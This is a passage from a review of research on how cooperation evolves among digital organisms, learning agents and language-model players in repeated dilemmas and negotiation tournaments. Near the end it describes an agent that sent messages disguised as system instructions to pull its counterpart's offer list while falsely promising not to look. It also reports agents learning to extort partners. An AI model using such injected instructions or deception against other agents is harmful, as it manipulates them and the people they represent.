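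The programs met partners at random and had no memory of earlier encounters, so direct reciprocity was impossible. Stealing still stayed low. Theft drains the energy that both programs need to run, and a thief may run out before it finishes copying itself. Programs that don't steal can save energy from one encounter to the next and use it to run faster. A program with 200 units of energy executes about 80% of the instructions against a partner with 50, so it may overwrite a thief before the thief can act.

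"Cooperation" here means little more than not stealing, since even a cooperative program reproduces by overwriting its partner. Thieves also persisted. In one set of experiments, the researchers made stealing easier to evolve and varied the amount stolen and the share the thief kept. Thieves averaged between 8% and 31% of the population depending on the amount stolen, and the share they kept made little difference.

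To find out why stealing stayed rare, the researchers built a simpler model in which players always cooperate or always defect, and those with more energy are more likely to reproduce. Defectors took over when reproduction depended on energy after the interaction, but cooperators took over when it depended on energy before the interaction, even though the payoffs were the same. Most simulations in this literature base reproduction on energy after the interaction. Jha and colleagues' programs could evolve the timing themselves.

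Jha and colleagues also measured the programs' complexity by how much further the population's code could be compressed than its mix of bytes would predict. Programs became more complex when they met only their neighbours than when they met partners at random. When energy was spread unevenly, populations with random meetings stayed simple, while those with local meetings evolved more complex programs that kept more energy. These comparisons support the idea that local interaction contributes to complexity, but they don't show that the dilemma itself made the programs more complex.

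In another experiment, programs could earn energy by solving sums. A program could add a number it received to a constant of its own, or add it to its partner's number, which took more instructions to read. The first program to solve the joint problem earned energy for both, but its partner could then solve the individual problem and come out ahead:

| Energy earned, in multiples of 24 | Partner solves the joint problem | Partner solves its own problem |
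|---|---|---|
| Program solves the joint problem | 6 | 2 |
| Program solves its own problem | 7 | 5 |

The programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem, and did so more often when they lived among neighbours. They therefore took on extra computation to cooperate. But they solved fewer problems of either kind when free energy was plentiful, so the extra computation depended on scarcity as well as on having a partner. Because the programs couldn't remember their partners, they evolved nothing like the social skills Humphrey had in mind.

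## Training learning agents to cooperate

In the evolutionary simulations, players mostly keep the strategies they inherit, and the population changes because some players leave more copies than others. A learning agent changes its own strategy as it plays, doing more of whatever has earned it points. Two such agents can settle on cooperation or defection, but cooperation is hard to reach because each is learning about a partner that is also changing.

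### Learning from reward

Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust behaviour to increase reward. One of the simplest is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation might be the outcome of the last round, which gives the table eight entries. After each round, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

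Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the payoff, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action in that situation. The learning rate α determines how far one round moves the estimate. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 estimates the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation at 20. It cooperates, its partner defects, and it gets 0 points in a new situation where its best action has a value of 10. The estimate falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 18.9. The agent usually chooses the action with the higher value, but sometimes picks at random to keep testing the alternatives.

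The discount factor γ makes a point earned n rounds from now count for γⁿ points today. It has the same role in the formulas as the game's continuation probability δ, but γ is a property of the agent. An experimenter can therefore raise γ to make an agent more patient without making its partner any more likely to return.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the strategy directly. Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating, and let V1(θ1, θ2) be agent 1's expected total reward. Agent 1 estimates how a small change in each of its own numbers would affect V1, adjusts those numbers slightly in the direction that raises V1 fastest, and repeats.

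In their basic form, both methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Researchers call an agent that does this a naive learner.

### Why two naive learners end up defecting

Suppose cooperating costs a player c points and gives its partner b. The partner cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and q after the player defects. In a long match, each additional cooperation costs the player c and earns back b(p − q) through the partner's response. As Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show, cooperating more therefore raises a player's reward only if

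p − q > c/b.

They call p − q the partner's degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player that ignores what its partner does.

With b = 2 and c = 1, an agent gains from cooperating only if its partner is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates (p) than after it defects (q). If p and q are random, only one partner in eight meets this condition, so most agents start by learning to cooperate less, whatever their partner did last. As their own p and q fall towards zero, the difference between them shrinks too, which gives their partners even less reason to cooperate.

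An agent could escape by retaliating, since a high p − q would give its partner a reason to learn to cooperate. A naive learner can't discover this because it holds its partner's strategy constant when estimating V1.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners in 50 runs with payoffs T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. These are the payoffs for b = 2 and c = 1 with 2 points subtracted from each. The learners averaged −1.98 points a round, which is close to constant mutual defection. Their discount factor was 0.96, and tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of only 1/2 in this game to withstand both defectors and alternating players. Mutual cooperation was therefore an equilibrium, but the learners didn't reach it.

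### Shaping how a partner learns

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, LOLA, takes its name from the paper's title. Agent 1 no longer tries to increase V1(θ1, θ2). Instead it tries to increase

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

its reward after the co-player has taken its next learning step, Δθ2. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, so that

Δθ2 = η∇θ2V2(θ1, θ2),

where η is the co-player's step size and ∇θ2V2 is the direction that raises the co-player's reward fastest. This step depends on θ1, so agent 1 can influence what the co-player learns by changing its own strategy. For small steps, agent 1 moves in the direction

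∇θ1V1 + η(∇θ2V1)ᵀ∇θ1∇θ2V2.

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second is the product of how much agent 1 gains when the co-player's strategy changes and how agent 1's strategy affects the direction of that change. Influencing a co-player's learning in this way is called opponent shaping.

This can lead to reciprocity because agent 1 always gains if the co-player cooperates more, and the co-player learns to cooperate more when agent 1's p − q exceeds c/b. The second term therefore gives agent 1 an incentive to reward cooperation and punish defection.

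| Pair of learners | First agent's points a round | Second agent's points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat and scored near −1, the payoff for steady cooperation. An agent scores higher with LOLA than with naive learning whichever method its partner uses, so two selfish agents choosing between the methods would both choose LOLA. When Foerster and colleagues had two LOLA agents estimate their updates from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly, the agents averaged −1.17.

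Later work found several weaknesses in LOLA. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), it requires knowledge of the co-player's learning rule, depends on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and considers only the immediate effect on the co-player's learning. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) showed that LOLA can push agents away from a game's fixed points, where ordinary learning would have stopped. When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Successors addressed these problems separately. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addressed the mistaken assumption, while stable opponent shaping combined LOLA with a steadier method called look-ahead.

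### Shaping without a model of each step

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues published a method called model-free opponent shaping, which treats the co-player's whole learning process as a longer game. The shaper plays a match, the co-player updates its strategy, and they play again. The shaper learns to maximise its total reward over many of these matches, so it can accept a few low scores while it influences how the co-player learns. It learns from the results of the matches, so it doesn't need to calculate how the co-player learns.

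Opponent shaping requires two kinds of memory, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* calls history and context. History covers the current match and lets the agent retaliate, while context covers earlier matches and shows how the co-player's strategy is changing. The method also needs one agent to learn quickly and the other slowly, so the experimenter must choose in advance which agent will shape the other.

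Advantage Alignment, which Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces shaping to a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent expects on average in that situation. The method multiplies the agent's advantages so far in the match by the co-player's advantage in the present round, and makes the agent's action more likely if the product is positive.

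| The match so far has gone | Action that benefits the co-player | Action that harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Well for the agent | More likely | Less likely |
| Badly for the agent | Less likely | More likely |

This builds reciprocity into the learning rule, but it still relies on assumptions about the partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) groups it with LOLA among the methods that explicitly model the co-player's learning.

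Shaping doesn't necessarily lead to fair cooperation. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it gained 0.72 points a round over mutual defection, while its partner gained 0.46. The naive learner was still better off than with another naive learner, but a more capable shaper can take a larger share. Weis and colleagues describe an account by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in which the best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, where the shaper teaches its partner to cooperate and then exploits that cooperation.

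In the same account, two agents that try to extort each other can end up cooperating. An extortioner has to reward its partner for cooperating, or the partner would have no reason to do so. So when two extortioners are both learning, each teaches the other to cooperate more.

### Learning to recognise a partner within a match

Weis and colleagues found that this process can happen without hand-built shaping. Their agents are small recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one round to the next. Each agent plays half its matches against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, with no label identifying the type of partner. A match lasts 100 rounds, with payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

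The agent's weights stay fixed during a match, but its behaviour can change as it gathers evidence about its partner. Researchers call this in-context learning. An agent that does it well can work out its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply before the match ends.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two training methods, each run ten times. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient method. Weis and colleagues designed the other, in which the network learns to predict the course of a match. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and is more likely to choose the move with the higher predicted reward.

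The agents defected when the researchers removed the random partners. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start of each match either the exact strategy of a random partner or that the partner was another learner. In both cases, the agents had no reason to learn to infer a partner's strategy from its behaviour.

To see how this ability could lead to cooperation, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

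1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy within a match and move to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a match, and training then made both more cooperative from the start.

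The actor-critic extortioner in the second stage earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation. At these payoffs, its partner could have averaged at most 0.5. The extortioner trained with the other method earned about 0.9. Actor-critic training was less reliable in the third stage, where some of its five runs returned to defection.

These agents learned to cooperate selectively. Partway through training, they mostly defected against random partners that did not behave like tit-for-tat. The trained automata were also selective, but they used a handshake to identify their own kind, whereas these agents respond to whether they can influence a partner. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large AI models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. Their evidence, however, comes from networks with 128 hidden units playing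 a game with two actions.

### When agents learn at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin's October 2026 paper shows that even naive learners can learn to cooperate if they are part of a population and learn at different speeds. They simulated 2,500 agents, each defined by the probabilities p and q, with b = 1 and c = 1/2. Every agent played all the others and then adjusted p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest. The starting strategies were random, and there was a 0.1% chance of error.

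| | Same learning rate | Different learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 0.2 for every agent | Random, from 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Final strategy | Always defect | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Points a round with that strategy | 0.0005 | 0.499 |
| Return to full reciprocity after a disturbance, 500 simulations each | Never | Always |

If everyone always tried to cooperate, they would earn 0.4995 points a round, so the second population did almost as well as possible.

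In both populations, q, the probability of cooperating after a partner defects, first fell to its minimum for every agent. The probability of cooperating after a partner cooperates, p, began to fall too. But p matters little to an agent whose partners hardly ever cooperate, so the pressure to reduce it soon faded. By then, p had fallen only slightly in slow learners that started with a high value, and they remained in the population as near copies of tit-for-tat. In the population where all agents learned at the same rate, the agents had lost too much reciprocity to recover.

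Wolfe and Plotkin prove a condition under which the remaining reciprocators can lead the other agents to reciprocate. If a population contains only tit-for-tat and always-defect players, more than a third play tit-for-tat, and no agent starts forgiving defections, then at these payoffs every agent becomes more reciprocal. In the full simulation, agents did start forgiving as reciprocity spread. By the end, they cooperated after about half of all defections, the most that the formula for generous tit-for-tat allows at these payoffs.

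To check when the learning rates mattered, the researchers changed them once forgiveness had disappeared. The population that had started with different rates still reached cooperation after its agents all switched to the same low rate, and the other population still ended in defection after its agents switched to different rates. The variation therefore mattered early, when it preserved reciprocal strategies.

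The result depends on the payoffs and population size. Cooperation became more common as b rose relative to c, but at some low ratios it failed no matter how much the learning rates varied. Populations of 10 often had mixed outcomes, whereas populations of 1,000 almost always reached the same outcome under the same conditions. Small random changes to the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to generous strategies, so different rates aren't essential. However, two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting.

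### How much the future has to count

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) asked when cooperation is stable for Q-learners that remember one round. They tested whether each action a strategy prescribes earns more than the alternative, assuming the agent follows the strategy afterwards. If every prescribed action does, small changes to the agents' value estimates die away.

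To apply the test to win-stay, lose-shift, suppose two agents using this strategy are cooperating. If one defects, it saves c points now, but both defect in the next round and each earn b − c fewer points before returning to cooperation. An agent therefore does worse by defecting if γ(b − c) is greater than c.

| Strategy | Condition | Discount factor needed, b = 5, c = 1 | Discount factor needed, b = 2, c = 1 |
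|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | Above 0.2 | Above 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | Above 0.25 | None is high enough |

Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Both conditions match the thresholds for resisting always defect in the evolutionary calculations, with γ in place of δ. Grim trigger also becomes unstable when γ is high and agents rarely try random actions.

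Tit-for-tat isn't stable at all in this analysis. A patient Q-learner facing tit-for-tat gets more reward by cooperating, even after its partner has defected, so it learns to cooperate unconditionally and stops playing tit-for-tat. In evolving populations, unconditional cooperators spread among error-free tit-for-tat players only by drift, but here the agent has an incentive to switch.

Geng and colleagues ran 100 simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999. The agents started out preferring defection in every situation, yet typically learned win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting is also stable, and the researchers attribute the switch to cooperation to chance. Each agent updates its estimates from a limited batch of rounds, and an unusual batch can make cooperation look better than defection. The noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of rounds in a batch, so quartering the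 batch size doubles the noise. The researchers tested this directly in a stag hunt, where agents stopped defecting sooner with smaller batches.

In this analysis, patience is therefore necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners defected even with a discount factor of 0.96. However, b was only twice c in their game, so win-stay, lose-shift would not have been stable at any discount factor.

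### How many neighbours an agent has

Two studies from August 2026 placed Q-learners on networks, where each agent can meet only its neighbours. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) used 32 agents and payoffs with b five times c. Each agent met randomly chosen neighbours and saw only its current partner's last action, which the partner might have taken against someone else. The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran 100,000 rounds of interactions on each network.

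Dense networks usually ended in defection. When pairs of agents were connected at random, most networks reached complete mutual defection once the chance of a link exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours per agent. The proposed explanation relies on the discount factor. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to keep meeting the same strategy, so its present action has less effect on how others will treat it.

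The number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. In one type of network, the researchers rewired some of the links, which shortened the paths between agents without changing the average number of neighbours. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. The researchers suggest that defection spreads faster when fewer links separate the agents.

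Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners from everyone else in the network. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only a possible partner's past actions. When they also saw the partner's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions if they saw one past action, but was above 50% if they saw five or ten. Son and colleagues argue that identity helps defectors more at first, because a defector can learn to exploit one particular victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately how to handle every agent that selects it.

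In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied how many neighbours each agent observed and played against. They placed 2,500 agents on a square grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. Every agent saw how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round, then chose one action to use with all of them. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours on the grid and with four in networks where some agents had many more links than others.

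Even the best setting produced only modest cooperation. With three neighbours, an agent typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and defected for about 15. The dilemma was mild, with T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, so cooperating lost an agent 0.1 points and gained its partner 1.1. When the discount factor was 0.7 or lower, cooperation was negligible for any number of neighbours.

Ku and colleagues conclude that agents need enough information to find opportunities for reciprocity, but not so much that they can't learn how to use it. An agent with 12 neighbours has 13 situations to learn about, and rarely encounters some of them. But the design allows other explanations. An agent that takes the same action towards everyone can't punish one defector without also punishing its other neighbours, and the more neighbours it has, the worse this problem gets. On the grid, agents with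 fewer than four neighbours also seem to have drawn them independently. If so, an agent with one neighbour had only a one in four chance of being watched by that neighbour.

### When cooperation takes many moves

In these 2026 experiments, an agent cooperates by choosing an action labelled "cooperate". In a gridworld, where agents move around a board of squares, an agent has to learn a pattern of behaviour that benefits its partner and recognise from the partner's movements whether the partner is also cooperating.

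Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had devised. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then switched between them as in tit-for-tat, whereas LOLA agents had to learn to reciprocate.

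| Learners in the Coin Game | Coins of the agent's own colour | Combined points per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | About 50% | 0 |
| LOLA, estimating the co-player's strategy from its play | About 60% | 0.2 |
| LOLA, with access to the co-player's parameters | About 80% | 0.6 |
| Full cooperation | 100% | 1 |

The last column follows from the scoring rule. When only 60% of the coins an agent takes are its own colour, the pair gets only a fifth of the possible gain per coin. The more successful version of LOLA could read the numbers inside its partner's network, which a real agent could rarely do.

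In the Coin Game, a learning rule produced some reciprocity when actions took several steps, though less reliably than in the two-action game. This result doesn't show that the newer mechanisms will transfer. Weis and colleagues reported cooperation through in-context learning only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Son and colleagues left dilemmas with longer sequences of actions to future work. An agent in a gridworld gets fewer clear signals of its partner's strategy per match, so it may have more trouble inferring that strategy before the match ends.

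### Checking a trained cooperator

Experimenters should test agents with partners from outside their training. Weis and colleagues trained agents only against random memory-one strategies, then tested them against specific ones. Partners with longer memories would be a harder test. So would agents from separate training runs, because two agents that have learned together may share habits that other agents lack.

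Experiments with learning agents require several runs from different random starting points, just as evolutionary simulations do. The experimenter should report each run separately, because an average can hide a split between pairs that always cooperate and pairs that never do.

An experimenter can search for exploiters by freezing the trained agent and training a new one to score as highly as possible against it. If the new agent earns more than R, it has found a way to exploit the first agent's cooperation. Foerster and colleagues tried a limited version of this with a learner that expected its co-player to use LOLA. This learner earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent would have earned. Foerster and colleagues did not test exploiters that search more widely than gradient methods do.

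The effect of the learning rate should be tested separately. Wolfe and Plotkin's populations reached opposite outcomes at the same average learning rate, and in Ku and colleagues' experiment a higher rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. Weis and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings for each actor-critic experiment and reported the best-performing combination. Their learning rates ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. It would be useful to know how many of the other combinations also led to cooperation.

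Finally, agents should play a single-round version of the game. If they cooperate as much in it as in the repeated game, reciprocity can't be the reason. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners could keep cooperating in single-round games if they started with optimistic estimates and rarely tried random actions. With b = 2 and c = 1, this could happen when an agent chose at random less than about 29% of the time. Each agent would have earned more by defecting, but their estimates never became accurate enough for them to settle on it.

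## Using language models as players

Evolving networks and Q-learners start with no information about cooperation, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including decades of papers about the prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates first and answers defection with defection, it may have learned that strategy before the experiment began.

Retraining a large language model after every match would be expensive, so researchers usually leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Selection instead changes the mix of models in the population, the prompts they receive, or the strategies they write. Such an experiment can show which of a model's existing behaviors do well against certain partners, but not that selection created those behaviors.

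| What the model writes | What selection usually acts on | What the design can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | The number of copies of each model | How a model responds to a particular history of play | The model may misread the history |
| A whole strategy in advance | The prompt behind the strategy | What kind of player the model designs | A model may not play the way it writes |
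| Advice for the next generation | The advice | Whether cooperation builds up as text is handed on | It is hard to separate the advice from what the model already knew |

### Choosing one move at a time

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues gave models the rules and the history of play as text and asked for the next move. GPT-4 scored well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but if its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match. It did worse in games where the players had to coordinate, for example by taking turns.

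*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used this design to test whether models respond to the continuation probability, δ. Six of its seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The prompt contained the usual payoffs, the chance of the match ending after each round, the moves so far, and an instruction to maximise total score. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, all the players played one another, and the program then gave high-scoring strategies more copies.

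| δ | Models | Google model's cooperation | OpenAI model's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63% | 81% |
| 0.75 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 80% |
| 0.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 2% | 96% |

At δ = 0.25, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, and always defecting earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperating does. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from 2 players to 16, while suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first, made up the other 8. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was eliminated by the third phase. But at δ = 0.9, in the tournament without mutation, GPT-4o mini finished with 3 players and Gemini with 2.

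The seventh tournament, run at δ = 0.9, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds, but when a partner had just exploited them, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude and Gemini each gained copies during the tournament, while GPT-4o mini lost one.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final numbers mean little. The program also rounded each strategy's number of copies to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies normally needed a score about 12% above average to gain a third. With the newer models at δ = 0.75, the population didn't change in five phases. The researchers describe this as an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding hid smaller advantages.

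### What the written reasons show

The models wrote a short rationale before each move, almost 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 94% of the rationales on which both classifiers agreed, and the OpenAI models did so in about 76%. Gemini and the OpenAI models each discussed the partner's behaviour in about three quarters of these rationales.

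The researchers argue that the rationales help determine the moves, and their most interesting evidence comes from mistakes. At δ = 0.25, Gemini once miscalculated the average length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. In another match, GPT-4o mini's partner had just defected, but the model wrote that both players had cooperated throughout, and it cooperated again. In both cases, the move fits the mistaken text better than the actual situation.

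But these are two cases among thousands, and one misreading could have produced both the rationale and the move. A more direct test would change the rationale before the model chooses and see whether the move changes too. GPT-4o mini also gave the 75% chance of the match ending as one reason to build trust, so a model can mention the horizon without properly accounting for it.

### Models from 2026

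In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The models agreed closely in coordination games but differed greatly in how much they cooperated.

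| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

In these results, cooperation varied widely between models from the same developer. Among OpenAI's models, the cooperation rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o mini, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The contrast that Payne and Alloui-Cros found between trusting OpenAI models and ruthless Google models therefore doesn't hold here, and a developer's name is a poor guide to how its next model will play.

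Some of these comparisons are uneven. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other sixteen, mostly smaller models, also played each other. Part of the gap between small and large models may therefore come from their partners. But differences in partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it hardly ever cooperated even in the first round.

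Affonso suggests that Claude's cooperation in round 10 reflects terminal cooperation, meaning it treats cooperating as a goal in itself. People typically cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds. However, a simpler explanation is that Claude kept reciprocating without accounting for the end of the match. At its average response rates, it would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Affonso also acknowledges that the models may not apply backward induction.

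Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. It exploited the last round but did not follow backward induction any further.

### A tournament against 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 existing strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did as well as the best existing strategies, and sometimes better.

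This is weak evidence, partly because the paper doesn't name the models. It also emphasises wins and score differences, although tit-for-tat can score well without ever beating a partner. In a test where the partner changed strategy partway through, models rivalled or surpassed people according to the abstract, but did worse according to the list of contributions. In the results, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt, and ten human participants took 5.4.

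The payoffs are also inconsistent with the cooperation rate. The table lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the model against fixed strategies, while it cooperated 81.4% of the time. At the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4 points a round.

### Evolving strategies that models write

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* that earlier work found models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as a partner copying their moves. They therefore asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies in advance. For each of three types of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs, which the researchers could inspect before running.

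The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds in populations of 12. Each player had a fixed attitude and drew a new strategy of that type for every match, so selection acted on the attitude requested in the prompt. The researchers used the same Moran process as Knight, Harper and colleagues, and stopped each run when only one attitude remained.

The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved similarly. Most opened by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat, while aggressive strategies usually opened by defecting. When the population started with four players of each attitude and the players made no errors, it became entirely aggressive in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. If attitude had made no difference, the figure would have been 33%.

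*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players. The last column is for runs in which the prompt hid the game inside a story, such as a trade negotiation.

| Model | Four of each attitude | Four of each, 10% errors | Eight of 12 aggressive | Eight of 12 aggressive, story prompt |
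|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 46 |
| If attitude made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Aggression was therefore still at a disadvantage with the newer models, except with ChatGPT-4o when aggressive players started in the majority. Its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against the aggressive ones, so cooperators did badly until they had enough other cooperators to play with.

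Errors made aggressive outcomes more common in all the balanced populations in the table. With a 10% error rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.07 points a round with each other, down from 2.99. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 in a long match with errors, so Claude's strategies handled errors even worse than tit-for-tat does. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62.

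Willis and colleagues also had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies. This improved the aggressive strategies, mostly by making them cooperate more. The researchers warn that rewriting could make aggression more viable, but when ChatGPT-4o's aggressive players started in the majority, they took over in 49% of runs after rewriting, down from 66%.

The label "aggressive" describes what the prompt asked for, so an aggressive outcome doesn't always mean constant defection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time. Comparisons between developers are uncertain. In the 2026 study, each developer's model turned its own strategies into programs, so differences in coding may have affected the results. Zúñiga Bolívar also used only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and rerunning the simulation can't show how much another set would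 have differed.

### Handing advice to the next generation

A model's strategy can also pass to later players as written advice. Advice from high scorers goes into the prompts of new players, who may follow or change it. Researchers call this cultural transmission because the players inherit text.

Zúñiga Bolívar describes two studies of cultural or evolutionary selection among models. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used the donor game, in which one player gives up something to give another a larger benefit. The game tests indirect reciprocity, where players help those who have helped others, so a partner's reputation matters more than how that partner has treated the player. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

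In the other study, Willis and colleagues simulated cultural evolution among hundreds of agents and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. This seems to conflict with the cooperative results from populations of 12. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the difference could come from population size or the way selection works. An experiment that varied one at a time could test this.

### A tournament of negotiators

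Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues organised a competition in which language-model agents could say anything to each other instead of only cooperating or defecting, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2026. According to a GlobeNewswire announcement (2026), participants from more than 40 countries created agents that competed in a round robin of over 180,000 negotiations. The tasks ranged from simple sales to contracts with several issues to settle.

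Warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. Its partners often walked away, so it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It reached agreements, did well for itself and left its partners with a good impression.

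Vaccaro compared this to the success of nice strategies in Axelrod's tournaments. The parallel is loose, because those strategies only avoided defecting first, whereas Therapist 2.0 was friendly while trying to take as much as it could. The ability to leave seems more important. In the model of free riders described by Brembs, leaving helped defectors because they could quickly find someone else to exploit, but here an agent lost the deal if its partner left.

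Besides warmth, preparation and deception also helped agents succeed. Before every negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its aims and when it should walk away. "Inject+Voss" sent messages disguised as system instructions, asking its partner to list its offers from opening to best and final. It promised that it wouldn't see the answer, then used the information to get better deals. This trick has no equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma, where players have only two moves.

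### Reasoning or recitation

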